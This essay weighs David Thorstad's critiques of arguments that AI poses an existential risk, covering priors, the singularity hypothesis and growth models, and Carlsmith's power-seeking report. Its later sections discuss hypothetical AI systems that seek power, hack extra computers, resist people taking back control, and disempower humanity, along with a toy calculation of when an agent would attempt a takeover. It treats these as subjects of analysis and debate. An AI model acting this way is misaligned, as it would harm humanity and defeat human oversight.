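# David Thorstad's critique of the arguments for existential risk from AI

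## What Thorstad argues and what standard of proof he asks for

David Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University and a persistent academic critic of the view that AI may well destroy humanity. He came to the subject in 2020 through a postdoctoral post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre connected to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. His contract reserved half his time for longtermism, which in its strong form holds that improving the far future matters more than anything else people can do now. He told Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their bioethics podcast, that he admired the movement's work on poverty and global health and saw its shift to longtermism as a step towards causes with less evidence behind them. He is a consequentialist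 himself, so he mostly disputes the estimates rather than the ethics.

In December 2022 Thorstad announced a blog, at first called the Ineffective Altruism Blog and now Reflective Altruism. In one of its series, "Exaggerating the Risks", he explains why he thinks the risk of existential catastrophe is substantially lower than many leading effective altruists believe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The series began with climate change, discussing its treatment in *The Precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and in a long report by John Halstead. Thorstad said he started there because the evidence on climate is comparatively good and a much-cited estimate looked far too high. In 2023 he turned to AI and to Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking systems, which he had reviewed before publication. Later posts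 in the series covered biological risk.

Thorstad's academic papers have a narrower scope than his blog. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, he told Jacob Haimes that he wrote about the singularity hypothesis (roughly, that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans) because the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom had defended it in print. He thought its popularity was already fading. He does not respond to forum posts in journals, so the conclusions in his papers cover only formally published arguments, and better versions could exist elsewhere.

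### The argument and the two claims against it

The argument Thorstad addresses goes back mainly to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first premise is that once AI systems can improve AI systems, they may pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence, far beyond any human in almost every field, before anyone can correct mistakes. The second is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything, including something its designers never intended. The third is that some means help with nearly every goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips both do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch them off, so both have a reason to take power from humans. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments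 to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds an earlier premise, that superhuman systems will have goals at all. She lists reasons for it, including that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it by accident. Some proponents draw a very strong conclusion from the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* states that, unless governments step in to halt development, "human extinction is the default outcome".

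Thorstad mainly claims that the case for existential risk from AI is underargued. He thinks some reasons support it, but fewer or weaker ones than such a strong conclusion needs. He also thinks the risk is low. He dislikes giving a number but, as Pierson and Gibert reminded him, he once said that if forced, he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes by 2100. That would be about one in 600.

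The two claims need different support. If an argument fails, it gives people no reason to change the view they held before they heard it. To show that the risk is low, Thorstad needs further evidence, and in the podcast he offers base rates. Many species last for millions of years. (An expected lifespan of a million years implies an extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century.) He can name only one mammal that disease has driven extinct, a rat on a single island. Humans are numerous and spread across the planet, and they can make vaccines.

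These are fair reasons to start with a low probability of extinction, but they apply much less to the other half of the definition. Thorstad restricts his own models to extinction, partly because most of the practical debate concerns it and partly because the mathematics becomes unmanageable otherwise. However, people who worry about AI often have in mind a future where humanity survives but has permanently lost control of its affairs, and the lifespans of mammal species don't help us estimate how likely that is.

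### What "extraordinary evidence" means

Thorstad often cites the maxim, associated with Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he answered that he just means implausible, that is, a claim with a low prior probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the maxim an exact sense:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

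Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who started at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) moves to about 1% (10 to 999). Someone who started at 10% (1 to 9) moves to about 53% (10 to 9). These figures are illustrative and aren't estimates about AI, but they show how two people can agree about the evidence and reason correctly, yet one ends up thinking the claim very unlikely and the other thinking it more likely than not. To reach even odds, the person who started at 0.1% would need evidence 999 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

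In the podcast, Thorstad makes the same point with a haystack. Pierson had objected that a person in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd, and that true claims of this kind are needles worth searching for. Thorstad replied that what matters is how reliably a searcher recognises a needle and how often the searcher mistakes hay for one. If, to use invented numbers, 100 of 100,000 stalks are needles, and a searcher picks out 90% of the needles but also 9% of the hay, the searcher comes back with 90 needles and 8,991 pieces of hay. Needles make up about 1% of this haul, which is ten times their share of the haystack, but the other 99% is hay.

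Thorstad agrees that much depends on the prior. "All of the disagreement is about priors", he told Pierson and Gibert. He says an hour's conversation with an effective altruist usually ends with both agreeing that there is little evidence. He then calls the claim crazy, the other person calls it plausible, and neither has any more reasons to give.

"All" seems too strong, since his papers criticize the evidence. If an argument raised someone's estimate of the risk from 10% to 53%, and Thorstad persuades them that the argument has no force, they return to 10%. That is a real change of mind, but a 10% chance of existential catastrophe is not low, and rebutting more arguments would not reduce it. Readers end up with an estimate as low as Thorstad's only if they started with a low one.

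### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad has one argument about the prior itself. He thinks effective altruists have come to place most confidence in the risks that scientists can say least about, a pattern he calls regression to the inscrutable. Researchers started with a list of things that might cause human extinction. Where they could gather evidence, as they could for asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, extinction turned out to be very unlikely (he credits effective altruists with showing this for nuclear war). Concern then settled on engineered pathogens and future AI.

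Thorstad objects to keeping the total risk estimate fixed after research rules out some of the possible causes. For example, suppose ten possible causes of extinction have a probability of 2% each, for a total of roughly 20%. If research rules out eight of them, the other two should stay at 2%, and the total should drop to about 4%. Anyone who keeps the total at 20% has to raise the other two to 10% each, although nobody has learned anything about them. Gibert compared this with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence of a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. If a reader knows that one of fifty sentences is false, and forty-nine turn out to be true, the last must be false. Without that knowledge, finding forty-nine true sentences is no reason to suspect the last. Gibert then suggested, and Thorstad agreed, that the comparison fails because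 an author has independent evidence that the book contains a mistake, whereas nobody has independent evidence that something terrible is going to happen.

That seems right unless one has separate grounds for a high total. But Thorstad also argues that the estimates for the remaining causes should fall heavily because the earlier alarms were false. This is harder to accept, since knowing the orbits of asteroids doesn't help us estimate the risk from AI. The false alarms count against the AI estimate only to the extent that the same people reached both by the same habits of thought. In that case they are a reason to trust those people less, but the argument itself still has to be examined.

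Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed the same correlation and interpreted it more charitably. He suggests that a person who first hears of a possible threat might reasonably give it a 10% probability. If the facts then became clear, there would be about a 90% chance that the person would worry less. The facts about climate change did become clearer, because researchers had tested models and a record of past temperature changes. For misaligned AI (AI with goals its designers did not intend), people had loose analogies, abstract arguments, and the behaviour of systems, such as those that play video games, that may not resemble later ones. Concern therefore stays high when the facts remain unclear. Garfinkel thinks this may well explain why AI tops the list, but he does not find it irrational. Someone can expect the worry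 to look misplaced in hindsight and still be unable to rule out the small chance that clearer facts would make things look much worse.

Garfinkel's post also shows how much people's starting points differ. Some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, a question that makes sense only from a prior near 50%. With the tenfold evidence from the earlier example, they would arrive at 91%. Garfinkel starts with a low prior and wants arguments to raise it. But he adds that even if the risk is small, he cannot see how anyone could become really confident of that. Thorstad's remarks on inscrutability face the same difficulty, because when evidence is scarce, a low estimate also has little evidence behind it and rests on the prior.

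### Why his papers give no probabilities

Thorstad does not give a probability of his own in his papers. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained that the papers do not contain adequate grounds for a number and that referees would rightly make him remove it. If a paper ended by giving some hypothesis a probability of 10^-100, readers could fairly complain that nothing in it supported the figure. He calls the arguments for a claim "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how weak the arguments are.

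He also says most of his academic readers need no persuading, because they have even less confidence in the claims than he does. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems because its targets seemed too weak to deserve criticism. The editor worried that publishing "a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy" to them. A referee for another paper, on the value of reducing existential risk, complained that the introduction was not harsh enough, and Thorstad changed it.

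These stories are good evidence about some philosophers' priors but poor evidence about AI, since an editor who rejects a paper for having silly targets has not examined the targets. Thorstad points out that Bostrom, Chalmers and many able colleagues at Oxford take the opposite view. The reticence is also a drawback, because "inconclusive" covers everything from a 30% chance to one in a trillion, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about a catastrophe.

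### Does a small chance justify precaution?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) bases his case on that difference. He argues that superintelligence is a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He thinks the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even without sudden jumps in capability, people might gradually lose power to AI systems. Because society should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, he concludes that AI warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, though he leaves open what form they should take.

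The 1% here is the probability that the technology arrives, not the probability of the catastrophe. Thorstad could accept that figure, or a far higher one, and still think survival very likely. The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can be confident of survival, and that premise raises the dispute about priors again.

Thorstad had criticised this style of argument two weeks earlier, in response to other posts by Chappell and by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit". A writer gives an implausible claim a small probability, offers no new evidence for it, and relies on the enormous stakes to make the case. Thorstad objects that anyone can name endless high-stakes claims, many of them ridiculous, and that a person who assigns each a 1% probability will have no idea what to do. He therefore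 thinks the probability needs its own extended argument. Chappell protested that he had only been explaining how expected value works, with illustrative numbers. He added that neither side may treat its own prior as the default that the other has to overturn.

Chappell seems to be right on this narrow point. A case can be underargued and still not be safe to ignore, and a one-in-600 chance of losing everything is clearly worth some effort to reduce. Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate for existential catastrophe this century, and the figure Thorstad reluctantly gives falls within that range. They still disagree about how much to spend, and at whose expense.

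Thorstad has a stronger reply here, because money spent on precaution could do proven good elsewhere. He puts the cost of saving a life now at around $5,000. Haimes estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024 and just over twice as much to global health and wellbeing. He added that both sums are tiny compared with the $150 billion of private investment in AI that year. Thorstad answered that a movement that prides itself on spending each extra dollar well must meet a high standard of proof before it takes money from causes backed by good evidence. He worries about other harms from AI, including autonomous weapons, fraud, deepfakes and surveillance by authoritarian governments, and he thinks that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from them. Pierson doubted that it does, because so much work on these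 harms is already under way.

One of Thorstad's readers, who generally admires his work, has also held him to his own standard. The reader objected to the instalments on biological risk, where Thorstad wrote that experts widely believe existential biorisk to be quite low. By this reader's account, Thorstad supported the statement with one group of health researchers, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other set of authors. He then cited a forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, but left out that the subject experts' estimate rose from 0.7% to 1%. The experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters' and about a third of Ord's, which is roughly 3.3%.

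The objection is good, and Thorstad's remarks to Pierson and Gibert about forecasts do not help him answer it. He said that long-range forecasts are mostly noise and bias, that skill over a year or two is no evidence of skill over a century, and that averaging widely scattered guesses about a tiny risk pushes the result up. The claim about averaging holds for an ordinary mean but not for a median, which a few extreme answers barely move. If his other two claims are correct, they discredit the superforecasters' 0.01% as much as the experts' 1%.

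## The singularity hypothesis

The argument from Bostrom and Yudkowsky depends on AI pulling far ahead of humans before anyone can correct mistakes, and the singularity hypothesis is their main reason for expecting that. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design still better ones. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim about its growth, and a discontinuity. The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to grow at an accelerating rate as AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems. This growth is supposed to continue until a discontinuity in human history, when humanity's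 fate depends on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth assumptions, so an AI system that matches people at difficult work does not undermine his critique.

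### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even a quantity that doubles every two years needs 20. Most defenders of the hypothesis want something faster, so they assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises. The simplest case is

dI/dt = kI²

where I is intelligence and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate is then kI, so a system twice as intelligent grows at twice the rate. The solution is

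I(t) = I₀ ÷ (1 − t/T), with T = 1/(kI₀)

Intelligence doubles at time T/2 and reaches infinity at time T. If T is 18 months, the first doubling takes 9 months, the second takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Thorstad reports that intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months in Bostrom's fuller model, which also counts the design effort of people outside the system. If c is that effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = k(c + I)I. Bostrom measures time from the point when the AI contributes as much as the people do. Their help speeds up the early growth, but intelligence still reaches infinity at 18 months, shortly after it has grown a thousandfold.

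No real quantity can grow to infinity in a finite time, so a hyperbolic growth formula has to fail at some point, and the question is when. As a caution, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Four reasons to expect a slowdown

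Besides the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, Thorstad gives four reasons for doubt. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers maintained this pace from 1971 to 2014 only by using vastly more labour and money, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Drug companies won more than 40 approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would have some advantages, such as handling large stocks of knowledge, but he thinks they too would find good ideas increasingly hard to come by. He also concedes that this may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump"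 past current knowledge, but he sees a problem when the difficulty compounds over many rounds of improvement.

His next reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations still take time to build, however good the algorithms are. One reader of the paper, posting as calebp, objected that the inputs to AI can often replace one another. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This weakens the claim that a single bottleneck is enough to hold back growth, but it doesn't apply where the slow step has no substitute.

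The third argument concerns physical limits. Chips overheat if they draw too much power, new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These facts show that growth must end, which hardly anyone denies, but not that it will end before AI is far more capable than humans.

Thorstad's last reason for doubting the hypothesis is that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each area, computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks defenders to name a measure that rises exponentially and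 writes that nobody has supplied a plausible one.

One candidate now is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026) cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026, about a 1,440-fold increase in four years.

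I doubt that this settles much, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. If a system makes mistakes at a constant rate per hour, halving that rate doubles the length of task it can manage. In chess, by contrast, every 400 points of Elo rating multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Self-improvement depends on how much better a system gets at AI research, which none of these scales measures directly.

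### The arguments from Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. He argues briefly that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad raises two objections, and both seem right. First, this is one data point from the very start of computing, when good ideas were easiest to find, so it can't show whether the same returns would continue through many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers.

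Bostrom's argument is more detailed. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the AI's intelligence. He bases this on Moore's law and software advances, arguing that if capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling this way.

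Thorstad says Bostrom has misread the history. Research effort grew rather than staying constant, and by 2014 each doubling of transistors took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Doubling transistors also does not double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model, with the facts corrected, would not yield even exponential growth.

The correction about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of intelligence, whereas the eighteen-fold increase is in effort per doubling. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, so a doubling at the end took eighteen times the effort of one at the start but added about three million times as many transistors. The effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If intelligence grew in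 proportion to transistor counts, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence lags well behind hardware, and Bostrom does need an argument against that.

Bostrom also describes ways that progress might speed up, such as larger training datasets, better hardware or a single brilliant software insight. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but too modest to produce an intelligence explosion, and says the third just restates the hope that one will happen.

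So Chalmers and Bostrom left the hypothesis underargued, but Thorstad sometimes claims more than that. Between the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), and the published version, he softened the abstract's description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" to "undersupported", and his recommendation from "very low credence" to "low credence". But he still writes in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", although he now adds that others may disagree. That claim has to rest on a low prior and on the four reasons for a slowdown, because rebutting two arguments can't support it.

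### Can growth accelerate when ideas get harder to find?

The main reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. Economists often model the growth of a technology, A, like this:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so if L stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work.

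Now suppose that AI does the research and that A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even though each idea is harder to find than the last. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over five years. With β = 1 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

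Moore's law, Thorstad's leading example of diminishing returns, passes this test. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times at a roughly steady rate. That implies λ is about five times β. There was no explosion because people were doing the research, and better chips did not increase the number of researchers. These figures don't establish λ and β for AI algorithms, but they do show that an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with acceleration.

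Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made a similar reply in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. Thorstad answered that he had listed diminishing returns as one reason for doubt and had never called them decisive, since anyone can overcome them by assuming stronger growth. He had asked for a strong argument on the other side. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity and that he was happy to leave the economic kind to economists. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, didn't see the distinction, because economists generally think that technological innovation drives long-run growth. A third asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of the event itself, to which good measurements of λ and β would be a reasonable answer.

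Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson develop the reply in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). In the philosophical half of the paper, they distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This seems plausible to me. If AI became ten times as capable in a year and then stalled, that would not be a singularity in Thorstad's sense, but it might leave very little time to fix a mistake. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, presents a similar view, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but a short burst of safety-relevant progress is credible.

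The empirical half of the paper gathers evidence on returns to machine-learning research and models when growth would accelerate. The evidence is thin. After a reader spotted errors in a draft, one corrected 90% interval for the returns ran from 0.82 to 2.42, and only values above 1 imply acceleration. The same reader doubted that doubling computing power doubles research labour, since copies of one AI system share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to settle for weaker candidates.

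Thorstad's paper already leaves some room for the weak version. In a footnote, he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. He could accept one of them without accepting that machines will exceed us as we exceed mice, but his rebuttal of the singularity hypothesis would then be less useful against the wider worry about AI.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) challenges a different assumption. In the standard model, any number of researchers can work usefully at once, and each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. But no number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try some things before others. Research needs ways of dividing work, coordinating it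 and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion, but says that researchers have barely studied the crucial quantity, how fast parallelization technology improves.

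*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and treats new insight as serial work that extra agents don't speed up at all. Even so, an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could do a year of such work in a few days. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks therefore has better support than it had in 2024, but the bottlenecks limit the gains from adding researchers rather than from speeding them up.

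### AI research in 2026

Burtsev (2026) explains in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that fast progress is poor evidence of whether AI self-improvement is compounding. His model compares how strongly a gain in AI capability feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains compound when the feedback is stronger. More money and chips can speed up progress without changing that balance, and a process that has just begun to compound may look ordinary. In one of his illustrative runs, the feedback never becomes strong enough to compound, yet it still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

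According to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's research agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June 2026. AI is clearly contributing to AI research, and its contribution is growing quickly. But more hours of work need not mean proportionally more results, and tasks that are hard to automate could hold progress back as they take up a larger share of researchers' time. According to Fortune (2026), people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that researchers ran more experiments as they used agents more, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents' share of the gain is unclear. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take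 a person four to eight hours still needed human help at least once.

Agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but open-ended research is harder to automate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect this, since routine work speeds up while new ideas remain scarce. But two cases can't show that agents will keep falling short at open-ended research.

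According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Gains of that size count against Thorstad's suggestion that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable, and against his use of the slowdown in hardware as a reason to expect slower AI progress. Determining whether λ exceeds β would also require knowing how much research effort the progress took.

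All this makes the weak version more credible than it was when Thorstad wrote, but growth over many orders of magnitude remains about as speculative as before. METR researchers who helped write a 2026 paper on the subject take a similar position in a note on that paper (METR, 2026). They say the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none of the evidence for these overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

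### The case without a singularity

Thorstad commends people who try to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but says they take on extra burdens. (One is to show that less powerful systems could disempower humanity at all, which Carlsmith's report attempts.)

They also have to explain why one system would come to dominate. Bostrom expected superintelligence to emerge within minutes to years, fast enough for one project to overtake all others and become a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world. If progress is slower, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to react. Even fast progress may not produce a singleton. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, no laboratory's improvements compound on their own, but the laboratories learn so much from one another that the group's progress compounds. The result would be a fast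 takeoff with several leaders. Someone who fears this outcome must also argue that the leading systems would act together against humans, or that humans would lose control while the systems competed.

The other burden is to explain why people should act now. If the danger is distant, safety methods designed for current AI may be useless for what replaces it, just as methods for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be useless for deep learning. Later generations will also know more and have more money, and they may have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend it on. These are good reasons to wait if powerful AI is many decades away, but much weaker ones for people who expect steady progress to produce it within ten years, even without a sudden jump.

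## The Carlsmith report on power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in his Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues for existential risk from AI without relying on a singularity. He asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He doesn't assume any of the several kinds of rapid take-off he considers, including one in which a single system keeps improving itself. Fast progress would leave less time to correct mistakes, but he thinks people could lose control of AI systems in a slower transition too.

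Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one AI system to dominate the others. He points out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless in it. If the most capable AI systems all sought power in unintended ways while driving most of science and the economy, humans could become similarly powerless even if no AI system defeated its rivals.

### The six premises

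The systems that worry Carlsmith outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what having more power would do for them. Carlsmith calls it misaligned power-seeking when such a system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because something is wrong with its objectives. Suppose an AI system that runs an electrical grid cuts off one of two towns during storms because of a fault in its objectives. This behavior is misaligned and may be very harmful, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan electricity deliveries, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

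Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. Thorstad was one of the report's reviewers and gave his own probabilities.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% |
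| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 0.00002% |

The total comes from multiplying:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

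Moderate doubts about a couple of premises greatly lower the total probability. If the fourth and fifth premises each had a probability of 10%, the total would be about 0.2%. Thorstad's own estimates are different and give a total of about one in 4.5 million. The third and fifth premises account for most of the gap between him and Carlsmith. If he adopted Carlsmith's numbers for those two and kept the rest of his own, his total would be about 0.7%.

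Thorstad's 0.1% for the third premise is hard to defend. It means being 99.9% confident that safe systems won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Showing that Carlsmith didn't argue enough for the premise doesn't justify that much confidence that it is false. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer sceptical of the report's claims about power-seeking, gave the third premise 15% and the whole argument 0.4%, about 20,000 times Thorstad's total.

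### From useful power to catastrophe

Carlsmith's case for expecting power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for nearly any goal. He reasons that a system that plans well and has a faulty objective will therefore generally have a reason to acquire power. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and seekers for spotting them. The experimenters didn't reward either team for handling the blocks and ramps in the world, but the agents learned to grab them and lock them in place because this helped them win. This is a real but rudimentary case of agents discovering that resources are useful, though Carlsmith notes that the experimenters weren't trying to discourage this behavior.

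Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind slide between claims of very different strength. He separates three:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
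- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Goal Realization is easy to accept. In a 2023 blog post about the report, Thorstad remarked that even toddlers and toads could achieve more of their goals if they had more power. This doesn't imply that they are disposed to overthrow humanity.

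Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find such control unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

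A simple calculation, which neither author uses, shows how much Goal Realization leaves out. Suppose an agent thinks that an attempt to take power would succeed with probability p. Let G be what it would gain from the power, D how bad it considers the effects on humans, and L what it would lose by failing. By its own standards, the attempt is worthwhile if

p(G − D) > (1 − p)L

Goal Realization implies only that G is above zero. Suppose G = 100, L = 10 and p = 10%. An agent that cares nothing about humans (D = 0) favours the attempt by 10 to 9. An agent with mild scruples (D = 20) rejects it by 9 to 8. But if p rises to 90%, the second agent favours the attempt by 72 to 1. In the bank example, Thorstad is certain to get away with it, so only a large D deters him.

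Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection. He writes that most people don't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may therefore seem unambitious only because gaining power takes them so much effort, and it might take a very capable AI system little. This deals well with effort as a reason not to seek power, but it doesn't deal with scruples, because picking up a cheque harms nobody.

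Carlsmith agrees that ethics restrains people, and he allows that training might teach AI systems not to consider plans that involve seizing power. But such a system would understand that power served its objective and would have to keep ignoring that fact, which he calls "a delicate dance". He and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about whether ordinary training will give AI systems something as dependable as people's moral scruples.

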